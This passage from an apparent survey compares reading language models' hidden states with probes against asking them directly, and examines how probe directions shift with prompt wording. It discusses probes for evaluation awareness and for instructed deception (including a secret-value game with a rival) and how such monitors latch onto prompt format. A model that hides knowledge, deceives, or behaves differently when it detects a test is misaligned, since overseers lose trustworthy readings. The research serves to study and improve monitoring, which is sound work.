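They conclude that the answer and the probe mostly follow different prediction pathways, so the two can disagree even if the model has no hidden intent. The last column of the table supports this, because averaging the two could not have helped if the probe had picked up everything behind the model's answer.

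The CREAK result is the most dramatic, but also the least reliable. Liu and colleagues used only one prompt template and thought better ones probably exist. A model would also score this close to 50% if it gave nearly the same answer every time, even if it assigned "true" a higher probability for the true claims than for the false ones.

### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, replaced the single answer with a ranking. A model that knows where the Empire State Building is should rate both "NYC" and "New York City" above "Paris", whichever of them it happens to write. For each question, they therefore collect many candidate answers, pair every correct one with every incorrect one, and compute

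K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to its output, while an internal score may use hidden states. On this definition, the model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically reliable margin.

One of the researchers' questions is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table shows six candidate answers and their scores from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. For the "checking" score, the researchers showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct, and recorded the probability of the reply meaning "correct".

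| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Checking | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 = 0.375 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 8/8 = 1 |

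Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. By the model's probability of writing each answer, "Volvo" ranks above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none. When the model checks the answers, "Volvo Buses" ranks above three wrong ones and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" ranks above two. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, which is all K measures, but it scores every candidate below 0.5, so as a yes/no classifier it would have rejected both correct answers.

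The full study covered Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with about 1,700 test questions for each model. The questions were about who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. The team chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess. For each question, they took the model's top answer, sampled 1,000 more, and added the correct answer from the dataset if it was missing, as it was for 64% of questions. A separate language model graded the candidates. The probe was a linear classifier on the tested model's hidden state after processing the question and a candidate.

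The third external score was the probability of writing an answer, adjusted for its length. The probe had a higher average K than all three external scores in each of the twelve combinations of model and relation. Its average relative lead over the best external score was 40% (equivalent to a rise from 0.50 to 0.70), with a lead of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Checking was always the best external score, so the models were better at recognizing a right answer than at producing one.

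For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet in 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one once the researchers had added it to the list. In 7.2% of all questions, the model also gave this answer a probability below 1%. A model could still produce an answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples, since an answer with a probability of one in 10,000 would be missing from that many samples about 90% of the time, but asking repeatedly would be an impractical way to find it.

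The probe can't find a correct answer that is missing from the models' samples, because it only scores candidates that someone supplies. The models' top answers were correct 21.2% of the time. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy to 23.7%. Adding the missing correct answers to the candidates raised it to 32.0%, but this requires already knowing them.

### Does training the probe make the comparison unfair?

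The probe in *Inside-Out* was trained on 2,000 labelled questions, whereas the external scores involved no training. Gekhman and colleagues removed test questions from the training set so that the probe could not learn the tested facts from the labels. For marriages, they also removed couples that would appear in both sets with the partners reversed. They trained only on questions that the model had answered correctly, and paired the right answer with a wrong one to the same question, because the probe might otherwise have learned to recognize questions that the model tends to answer correctly. The probe performed nearly as well with half the training data.

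These precautions don't control for the form of the answers. Every correct training example was the model's top answer and matched the dataset's wording, while the wrong ones were sampled at a setting that makes output more random. A probe could learn from this to favour tidy, standard names. The correct answers that the researchers added to the test also had the dataset's wording, while the wrong answers they were compared with were sampled. "BMW" is as tidy as "Volvo Buses" but scored far lower, so form can't fully explain the scores. Testing the probe on wrong answers that also come from the dataset, such as other people's spouses, would show how much form contributes.

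Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, defend the use of labels. They regard the probe as a measuring instrument, so they don't count its training data as help given to the model. They argue that limiting the data to the number of examples that fit in a prompt would make the probe less precise without making the comparison fairer. To find out what the probe learns by itself, they train the same probe on token embeddings and count only what the hidden states add.

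That is a good answer to the question of what the vectors contain, but a weaker one to the question of whether to read or ask, because a researcher with 2,000 labelled questions could use them to improve the asking instead. Liu and colleagues tried this by training GPT2-XL on correct answers. Asking the retrained model beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe was still ahead by 1.7 points on BoolQ. Because retraining changes the model, some of the gain may be new knowledge rather than better expression of existing knowledge.

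A gap between probe and answer can also appear where the model has learned very little. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave nine sentences to OLMo 3 32B, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. They added a vector to the hidden states of one sentence and asked the model which one they had altered. Early in training, a linear probe found the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were right 11.1% of the time, which is chance. In the finished base model, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the answers 89.6%. But the same kind of probe was right 37.2% of the time on a network with random weights, against 11.3% with shuffled labels, so the network's design alone carries a trace of the added vector forward to where the probe reads it. The gap also depended on which layer the team altered. When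 they used layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished model's accuracy was only 37.7%. The probe's lead early in training is therefore better evidence that the model couldn't yet do the task than that it knew the answer and failed to report it.

### A model that always answers yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, located where such a gap arises. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion follows. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as an added "not" or two swapped names. The model answered YES to all 1,200, scoring 50%. A linear probe reached an AUC of 0.964 on forms of argument it had not been trained on.

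The logit margin, here the score for YES minus the score for NO, lies between the hidden states and the answer. The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. Used directly, without a trained probe, the margin had an AUC of 0.887. It was thus usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but it averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model answered YES even to the invalid ones.

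Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 2. The AUC is 1, but a threshold of 0 gives an accuracy of 50% because all four conclusions are judged valid. Moving the threshold to 3.5 makes every answer right without changing the model.

Villuri and colleagues corrected this by fitting a single threshold on 29 of the 30 forms of argument and testing it on the remaining one, repeating this for each form. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well, and requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to 81.4%, apparently for the same reason. The examples moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, while the order of the items stayed much the same (rank correlation 0.79). Letting the model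 reason at length before answering raised accuracy further, to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8% without any reasoning.

In larger models of the same family, little remained for the probe to add:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, choice limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with corrected threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
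| AUC, logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead in AUC, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model when it could answer freely because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Anyone who scored only the replies would have concluded that the larger model knew less logic.

The threshold also helps explain why wording affects accuracy so much. The team varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options for five models. Across the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), while the AUC of the margin changed much less. A threshold fitted to one phrasing carried over only partly to another. The 0.6B model already leaned towards YES before it was tuned to follow instructions, so the tuning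 did not cause the lean.

Changing the threshold can't repair a reversed ranking. When the answers were arbitrary letters, with "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 in one order of the options, meaning that it almost always ranked invalid conclusions above valid ones.

The probe's 0.96 also needs some discounting, because many of the false conclusions were implausible in themselves. A probe on hidden states from the conclusion alone still reached 0.817. The premises mattered most when the false conclusion swapped the roles of two things without changing the words. On those items, the AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

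### Can a threshold explain the hidden facts?

It is tempting to conclude that the 40% gap in *Inside-Out* is also a threshold problem. It can't be, because K depends only on the order of the answers to one question, and moving a threshold leaves that order unchanged. The checking score is in fact a logit margin in another form. Gekhman and colleagues used the letter "A" for "correct" and "B" for "incorrect" and computed the probability over these two letters only, so

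checking score = σ(logit of "A" − logit of "B")

Because σ is an increasing function, this score ranks answers exactly as the margin does. The two studies therefore made much the same comparison on models of similar size, but one found a large gap and the other found almost none.

This could be because the logic test puts everything the model needs in the prompt, while the factual test requires it to recall an obscure marriage or record label. The answer letters could also be a cause, since they badly disturbed the ranking in the logic test. The same distortion might not occur here, though, because *Inside-Out* assigned "A" to the correct answers, whereas the logic test assigned "B" to the valid conclusions. Repeating the factual questions with YES and NO would be an easy way to check whether the letters matter.

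### Three diagnoses and a maze

Villuri and colleagues turn the comparison into a diagnosis for models whose answers are no better than chance.

| Diagnosis | AUC of the logit margin | AUC of the probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | High | High | A corrected threshold or worked examples |
| Concealed knowledge | Near 0.5 | High | Only access to the hidden states |
| Absent knowledge | Low | Low | Neither |

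"Absent" here means that no linear probe finds more than the margin already shows, though a nonlinear probe might. The small model's logic answers mainly reflect a misplaced threshold, along with a little concealed knowledge.

One test of the diagnosis used claims whose truth can't be guessed from how plausible they sound. Each problem described an ant that starts at the centre of a grid and makes moves such as three units left and two units up. The model had to judge a claim about the ant's final position. Each false position was the true one for another path, and a probe given only the claim scored exactly 0.500.

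The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was little knowledge to read. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704, a lead of 0.118, which is larger than any in the logic test. Moving the threshold would help little here, because the margin barely ranks true claims above false ones. Concealed knowledge may be most common in tasks that a model can partly solve, though one maze and one small model are weak evidence for a general rule. In the 1.7B model, the margin's AUC on the maze task was 0.799, and a corrected threshold raised accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

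### When the model writes its own answer

When a model writes freely instead of giving a one-word answer, the style of its text can indicate whether the answer is right. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusion themselves and trained probes to predict whether it was correct. They compared the probes with a classifier given only ten visible features of the text, including its length, format and completeness.

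The visible features did as well as the hidden states when answers were labeled automatically by keyword matching (AUC 0.870 against 0.856). When two stronger models labeled the answers more carefully, the visible features did much better on the 4B model (0.947 against 0.818 under strict marking). The tested models tended to fail by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to see in the text. The keyword labels were also a problem because they depended partly on the form of the answer, so a probe could score well by predicting that form.

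The same caution applies to predictions made before the answer appears. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, probed the hidden states of a 2.6B-parameter model during the first 48 tokens of its reasoning on logic problems, using only texts that did not yet state an answer. The probe predicted success with an AUC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the probabilities that the model gave to its own words. On a second set of 1,164 questions, those probabilities and simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states did. Given a right and a wrong attempt at the same question, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time, in a test with 73 pairs, so difficulty does not fully explain its predictions. But another language model, fine-tuned to judge the same 48 tokens as text, did about as well, which means the text itself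 contained much of the information.

### Analogies: a gap that depends on the task

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) compares probes and prompts on two kinds of analogy. In one task, the model had to find stories that illustrate the same proverb as a given story. In the other, it had to find phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons that parallel a given phrase, as "strength might be weakened" parallels "health might be wounded". The score is mean average precision, which is 1 if all the true matches come at the top of the list.

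| Method | Stories | Sermon phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Small Llama 3 model, probe | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Small Llama 3 models, prompted | 0.35 | 0.17–0.18 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Distance between the phrases in the text | not tested | 0.98 |

McGovern and colleagues interpret these results as strong but inaccessible knowledge of rhetorical form and weak knowledge of stories. The last row undermines the claim about rhetorical form. Parallel phrases are usually next to each other, and a method that measures only how far apart phrases are in the text beats the probe. The probe's vectors came from a pass through the whole sermon, so they could reflect each phrase's position, while the prompts listed the candidates in random order to remove that clue. A fair test would give position information to both methods or to neither.

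The agreement on stories also offers little reassurance. In both tasks, the prompted Llama models ranked a true match above a false one only 45 to 49% of the time. That is no better than guessing, which would score about 0.35 on these lists of stories. The probe's identical score therefore suggests that neither method found much, whereas prompting worked for GPT-5.2 and Claude.

### Emphasis: a gap that better asking did not close

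The stress that people put on words when reading aloud is a better candidate for knowledge that a model cannot report, because people seldom describe it in writing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used audiobooks in which software had graded every word as not prominent, prominent or very prominent, based on pitch, loudness and duration. They gave Qwen3.8 27B only the text and compared ways of recovering the grades.

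| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each word's most frequent grade in the training data | 62.0% |
| Linear probe on token embeddings | 62.9% |
| Linear probe on the best layer's hidden states | 66.7% |
| Prompt without examples | 58.6% |
| Prompt with 500 example sentences | 62.0% |

Adjusting the model's answers helped little here. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis fitted a correction from the model's probabilities for the three grades to the true grades, but accuracy rose only to 62.3%. Asking which words a reader would say longest and loudest, or which of two words gets more emphasis, did no better than the original question.

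The prompted model did make some use of context. The team tested words that are prominent in some sentences and not in others, so that the word's identity gives no clue. Within these words, the probe on hidden states had an AUC of 0.69, the prompted model 0.63, and the probe on token embeddings 0.52. By the team's calculation, the prompted model's answers contained about 63% of what the probe gained from context. Prompted models also seem to rely on a rule of thumb that stress falls at the end of a sentence. GPT-4o gave the highest prominence grade to 81.4% of final words, but only 31.9% of them had that grade in the recordings.

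The model's answers may reflect a different but reasonable way of reading the text aloud. Two people who recorded the same text agreed on the grade for only 63.8% of words, and the probe, unlike the prompt, had a very large number of labels to learn from, so it could pick up what these recordings have in common. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis consider this the most likely explanation. If so, the result is less a sign of hidden knowledge than of a convention that is hard to convey in a question. Their control rules out a probe that merely memorizes words, but not one that learns from the labels how to predict stress from grammar and position.

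A larger gap appears in *MedProb* (2026), which uses medical questions to test models that take both images and text. Accuracy was 59.8% for free-text answers, 64.4% when each option was scored by its probability, and 78.6% for a probe. *MedProb* argues that the probe's 14.2-point lead over option scoring is too large for the answer format to explain. That is plausible, but the probe was trained on labelled medical questions. Comparing it with option scores that also had a few fitted corrections would show how much of the lead depends on the hidden states.

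### When reading adds something

Most of the large gaps between reading and asking shrink when the model is asked in a better way or the probe is compared with a stronger baseline. A researcher who finds a large gap should first compare the AUC of the probe with that of the logit margin, since accuracy also depends on where the threshold is set. If the margin ranks the items nearly as well, correcting the threshold or adding a few worked examples to the prompt will recover most of the difference. If it doesn't, the probe's training labels could still be used to improve the prompt or retrain the model, and a classifier that doesn't use hidden states might do as well as the probe.

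The obscure facts in *Inside-Out* are the best evidence so far that reading a model can reveal knowledge that even thorough asking misses. No practical amount of repeated asking would have produced the answers that the probe ranked first, and asking the model to check the answers ranked them less accurately than the probe did. The emphasis study also found an advantage for reading, but it was less than five percentage points.

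Even if the probe is reliably more accurate than the model's answers, the difference may be too small to justify replacing them. On the logic test, the 4B model made 82 errors, and the probe was right on 52 of those items. The totals imply that the probe was also wrong on about 30 items that the model got right, so replacing the answers would gain only about 22 correct items out of 1,200. Using both, as in the averages that Liu and colleagues tried, is likely to work better than choosing one.

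None of these comparisons covers the kind of conceptual knowledge that projections along a line are meant to read, such as which of two animals is bigger. For that, there is a simple way to ask well. Suppose the model's leaning towards the first animal is s when the whale comes first, and −s when the mouse does, but it also has a constant preference b for whichever comes first. The two margins are then

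m₁ = s + b and m₂ = −s + b, so (m₁ − m₂) / 2 = s

The preference cancels out, and computing s requires no labels or hidden states. Reading would add something if a direction or probe still ordered the animals better than s does.

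## Whether the reading changes with the surrounding text

A major reason to read embeddings instead of prompting a model is that its answers change with the wording of the question. This reason is weaker if the readings also change with the surrounding text. Token embeddings are the same in every text, but hidden states depend on the preceding words, so the hidden state for "whale" differs between "Tell me about the whale" and "We saw a whale". Even giving the model the word alone is a choice of text. We therefore need to know how much of a reading comes from the surrounding text.

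### Subtracting one wording from another

Researchers often build a direction without training a probe. They average the hidden states under two wordings and subtract one average from the other. Let x₁ to xₙ be n tasks, such as requests for a recipe or a translation. Let A and B be two texts that the researcher puts before each task, and let h(A, xᵢ) be the hidden state at a given layer when the model reads task xᵢ after text A. The difference-of-means direction is

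d = (1/n) Σᵢ h(A, xᵢ) − (1/n) Σᵢ h(B, xᵢ)

The score of a new text with hidden state h is then h · d. If A announces a test and B describes ordinary use, d should point from "in use" to "being tested".

Both sides use the same tasks, so whatever the tasks contribute by themselves cancels out. All the differences between A and B remain in d. If A is formal and mentions supervisors while B is chatty and mentions an app, d contains those differences along with the intended one, and adding more tasks does not remove them.

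### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much the surrounding text matters for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Noël wrote six texts that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs around identical tasks, each of which gave its own direction. To score a direction, Noël applied it to 400 prompts that an existing benchmark labels as tests or as real use, and took the largest distance between the AUC and 0.5 at any layer. A score of 0.2 means that the best layer had an AUC of 0.7, or 0.3 if the direction was reversed.

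The table shows scores for four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family. In every row, the test wording describes a trial that human supervisors are watching, and only the wording for ordinary use changes.

| Wording for ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with model size (log scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent halfway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
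| A service that an app calls | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would have reported that larger models are more aware of tests after trying only the agent wording, but less aware after trying only the private chat. Over all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Two earlier studies that disagreed about the direction of the trend both found correlations within this range.

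Correlations over only four models can easily be extreme. Noël calculates that if the slopes were noise, there would be an 83% chance of finding both signs for each of the six test wordings. The repeatability of the slopes is better evidence. When Noël split the 400 prompts in half, the slopes from one half correlated at 0.78 with those from the other, or 0.87 after adjusting for the smaller samples. Each wording therefore affects these four models consistently, though it might produce a different trend in four others. Reruns on two more families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, also gave both signs, although 83% of the correlations for OLMo-2 were positive.

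The directions also depended on the wording. Across ten models from four families, two directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while two from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37. A single task was enough to recover a pair's direction almost exactly.

Noël attributes 27% of the variation in the directions to what all 36 pairs share, 40% to the test wording and 32% to the wording for ordinary use. The average agreement of 0.37 is somewhat inflated because each pair shares one of its two texts with ten of the other 35. Based on these percentages, two pairs with no text in common should agree at only about 0.27. That is still well above the value near 0 expected of unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions, so the wordings have something in common. It could be awareness of being tested, or just vocabulary about grading and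 supervision.

### How little of the score comes from the model

Noël also divided the variation in the scores among the models, the wordings, the items and their combinations. Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for 0.8% of it. Most of the rest came from how each model responded to each wording. The largest model had the highest score under 14 wordings and the smallest model did under 11, so the choice of wording changes the ranking of the models. Differences between models accounted for more of the variation in the reruns, about 3% for Qwen3 and 13% for OLMo-2.

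The four models may be almost equally aware of being tested, so a share of 0.8% does not by itself prove that the measurement is bad. Averaged over all the wordings, their scores differ by only 0.023. Either way, one wording is not enough to rank them.

The reading also depended on choices that published methods leave open, such as which layers to search, whether to drop blank tokens, and how the file marks the end of a line. In a separate analysis of 12 versions of the procedure, such choices accounted for 27.5% of the variation, more than any other single source.

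### A direction without relevant content

The scores look less impressive next to a suitable control. Noël took pairs of prompts that Archit Manek had released with a 2026 study of evaluation awareness. For each pair, Noël subtracted one hidden state from the other and then randomly kept or reversed the sign of the result:

d = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random

The random signs remove any consistent difference between "test" and "use" but leave the texts and every other step unchanged. Directions built this way still reached 70 to 116% of the published scores, depending on the model and Noël's prompt format, and exceeded the published score in two of eight cases.

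A meaningless direction scores so well for two reasons. Taking the largest distance from 0.5 over many layers gives a positive number even for chance results. The 400 prompts are also easy to separate by their form, since those labelled as tests are artificial multiple-choice questions and the others are real requests from users. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUC of 0.993. Many directions that pick up a difference in format will therefore seem to detect awareness.

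### What the experiment covers

The main results come from open models with at most 7 billion parameters, and the reruns go up to 32 billion. Noël tested one concept in detail and repeated only the control on a second, refusal of harmful requests. The wordings were designed rather than sampled from what researchers write. One of the two disputed findings also held up better than the general criticism suggests. Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that evaluation awareness rises with model size. The correlation was 0.60 across 15 models, and correcting for the search over layers lowered it only to 0.56. Noël makes a claim about the method of measurement and leaves open whether models represent being tested.

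Evaluation awareness is also an unusually hard case for this method, because only the wording distinguishes a test from ordinary use. For a size direction, a researcher can put "big" and "small" into the same text, as Kozlowski and Boutyline did, so much of the text's own effect cancels out. Noël's cosine of 0.37 is therefore not an estimate of how unstable a direction for size or danger would be.

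### Relevant instructions and random words

If surrounding text changes hidden states, a well-chosen instruction might make them more informative. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy tested this in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?* with 26 templates: five instructions for each of four tasks (detecting toxic comments, judging sentiment, finding the topic and deciding whether one sentence follows from another), five strings of random words, and the plain text. They used three older models and trained new probes on the vectors from each template. The table gives F1 scores for detecting toxic comments.

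| Text before the comment | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.65 | 61.17 | 60.25 |
| Random words | 61.11 | 61.87 | 59.28 |
| Instructions about toxicity | 61.55 | 61.68 | 59.63 |
| Instructions about sentiment | 61.57 | 61.24 | 59.64 |
| Instructions about topic | 61.09 | 61.50 | 59.84 |

For BERT, asking about sentiment helped the probes as much as asking about toxicity. For RoBERTa, random words helped most, and for GPT-2 every template made the probes worse. Other tasks showed no consistent pattern either. The wording affected the probes, but more relevant instructions did not consistently help more.

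The differences in this table are also small, all below one point. Each template gets a newly trained probe, which can adapt to the template's effect on the vectors. The scores therefore measure how much a probe can still read, not whether the same direction works across templates. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy also embedded the template and the comment separately and averaged the two vectors. The effect of wording then vanished, because averaging adds the same vector to every comment and the probe's constant term can absorb it. The template can affect the scores only when the model processes it together with the comment.

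These results may not carry over to current models. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 learned from much less text, and their developers did not tune them to follow instructions. A model that cannot follow the instruction "Check for toxicity" is unlikely to process a comment differently when that instruction comes before it. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy express the same reservation.

### Does the probe change, or the model?

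Wording has a large effect on probes for newer models too. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B. Each probe was trained to detect whether the model had been instructed to be honest or deceptive when processing a factual statement. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. On the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

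Some changes of wording made little difference. Probes trained with instructions about evasion, exaggeration, forgery and three other kinds of deception gave scores that correlated at 0.84 to 0.97. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception takes several forms that need different probes. If so, changing the instruction sometimes changes the concept as well as the wording, and the probe should respond to that.

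When a score changes with the wording, the cause may be the probe or the hidden states it reads. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, separated these causes in a game played by Llama 3.1 8B. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained probes for the true value on conversations with allies and tested them on conversations with rivals, under 14 versions of the instruction to deceive. Probes trained separately for each version had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe trained on a fifteenth version had AUCs from 0.875 to 1.000 across the same 14 versions.

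In one version, the newly trained and unchanged probes were both perfect with allies, but with rivals the newly trained probe had an AUC of 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986. With an ally, the true value and the answer the model should give always match, so the training examples cannot show which one the probe has learned. With a rival they are opposites, so a probe that has learned the expected answer ranks the true values backwards. An AUC near zero therefore doesn't mean that the information has disappeared. Keeping one probe is not always safer, though. In a related test on Gemma 2 9B where the model had to work out the value for itself, unchanged probes fell as low as 0.282, while newly trained ones reached 1.000.

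In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, changes in wording mostly changed the probe. Lampinen, Li and colleagues found a case in which the hidden states changed, reported in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes–no questions. To keep the probe from just learning which answer the model was expected to give, they included prompts declaring an "opposite day", on which the model should answer everything wrongly. They then replayed a conversation in which the model plays a spiritual guide and eventually describes itself as a god.

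By the end of the conversation, the probe ranked false answers about chakras above true ones, while its rankings for general science questions stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers changed in the same way, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. The probe did not find a judgement in the hidden states that the conversation had left unchanged, although a probe trained on such conversations might have done better. The effect was weaker in the 12B model and slight in the 4B one, so tests on small models may understate it. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the change to role-play, partly because openly fictional stories had much less effect.

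Adding a document to the prompt can also shift a truth direction. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) subtracted the hidden state for a false completion from that for a true one, with and without a relevant document, and measured the angle between the two differences. In four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, the differences were nearly at right angles in the early layers and closest in direction in the middle ones. Documents that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the direction further than documents that agreed with it. The angle never reached zero, which is only weak evidence that the direction is unstable, because each difference comes from just two hidden states and partly reflects the details of a single statement.

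### Remedies and what they cost

Averaging over many wordings is the most direct remedy. Noël estimates the reliability of a comparison between models, from 0 to 1, as

reliability = M / (M + W/k + I/n + R/(k × n))

M is the variance between models, W is the variance in how models respond to wordings, I is the variance in how they respond to items, and R is the remaining variance. The comparison uses k wordings and n sets of items. If W is four times M, and I and R are negligible, one wording gives a reliability of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and 16 wordings give 1/(1 + 4/16) = 0.8, a conventional standard.

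In the main experiment, one wording and one set of items gave 0.018. Unlimited items would raise this to only 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. If models differ as much as published scores suggest, about nine wordings would be enough to reach 0.8, but a stricter calculation that treats the two sides of the contrast separately requires 56 test wordings. Current studies use far fewer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for example, derives its direction from one set of 16 paired prompts. Using 16 different wordings would help more than using 16 tasks in one wording, which would add little to a single task.

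Averaging also stabilizes the direction. If wordings contribute independently, Noël's shares imply that two directions, each averaged over ten different texts per side, would agree at about 0.79 instead of 0.27. This takes little computing, since Noël's ten main models took about six hours on one consumer graphics card. Most of the work is in writing texts that differ in everything but the concept, because averaging cannot remove any other feature they all share.

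Noël crossed both sides of the contrast, combining every test wording with every wording for ordinary use. This takes little computation, because subtracting pairs of just 12 average hidden states gives all 36 directions. Crossing shows which side causes the variation, but the 36 directions are not independent samples. Treating them as independent raised the estimated reliability of the full design from 0.257 to 0.629.

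A researcher can also vary the concept and a suspected shortcut independently. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) did this for Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of prompt. The table gives the percentage of each kind that a probe classified as tests.

| Training prompts | Test, benchmark format | Test, casual format | Real use, casual format | Real use, benchmark format |
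|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests and casual use only | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The probe trained on the usual contrast had learned the format of the prompts. Crossing format with whether a prompt was a test or real use corrected this, but someone first had to suspect the format and have the prompts rewritten. The new probe may instead have learned to recognize the collection of user conversations that supplied both kinds of real-use prompt. The casual tests were only the opening lines of dialogues from a reasoning benchmark, which hardly look like tests.

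Stored token embeddings don't depend on the surrounding text, but they lack the information that context adds, and no single token stands for a situation such as being tested. The researcher must still choose the words at each end of a scale, and this choice affected the direction even in the static vectors that Grand and colleagues used.

With any method, researchers can report the cosines between directions from different wordings, the score for each wording and the score of a control direction. When they compare conditions, they can also report results for both unchanged and newly trained probes, as Jayabahu recommends. This takes little extra work, but it may make the main result look less impressive. Directions can also agree closely without capturing the right content, for example if they all detect multiple-choice formatting.

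### How much independence remains

Only readings from stored token embeddings are fully independent of the surrounding text. They are enough to compare "whale" with "mouse" on a size scale, provided that both words are single tokens and the result holds for several choices of the opposite words that define the scale.

When the model reads ordinary sentences rather than a question, the result still depends on those sentences. In long conversations with Gemma 3, readings of general facts were fairly stable, but readings about the subject under discussion could reverse. A researcher can therefore claim that a reading is stable across the contexts tested, but not that it is independent of context.

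A reading is least independent of prompting when the model is given a prompt and its answer is ignored, because the prompt's wording can change the reading much as it changes an answer. This method is easiest to defend when both sides of the subtraction use the same prompt. That isn't possible for a concept such as being tested, which is introduced only by the wording.

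## Changing the representation to see whether the model uses it

A reading can stay the same however the text is worded and still describe something the model doesn't use. We can see how this happens in a network small enough to work through by hand.

Suppose a network judges whether things are bigger than a car. For each word it computes a hidden state of two numbers, (s, a). The number s is 1 for big things and −1 for small ones, and a is 1 for living things and −1 for the rest. The output weights then give

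logit margin = logit of "big" − logit of "small" = 2s + 0a

| Word | Hidden state (s, a) | Margin | Margin with a set to 0 | Margin with s set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whale | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| mouse | (−1, 1) | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| ship | (1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| spoon | (−1, −1) | −2 | −2 | 0 |

A linear probe with weights (0, 1) on the hidden state (s, a) reads only a, and it separates living things from the rest without error. But the model's output weight on a is zero, so changing a can't change the answer. This can't be determined from the hidden states alone, because s and a vary equally and a probe reads both equally well. It depends on the later weights, and a real model has billions of those, which makes them hard to inspect directly. Researchers therefore change the hidden state and measure the effect on the output.

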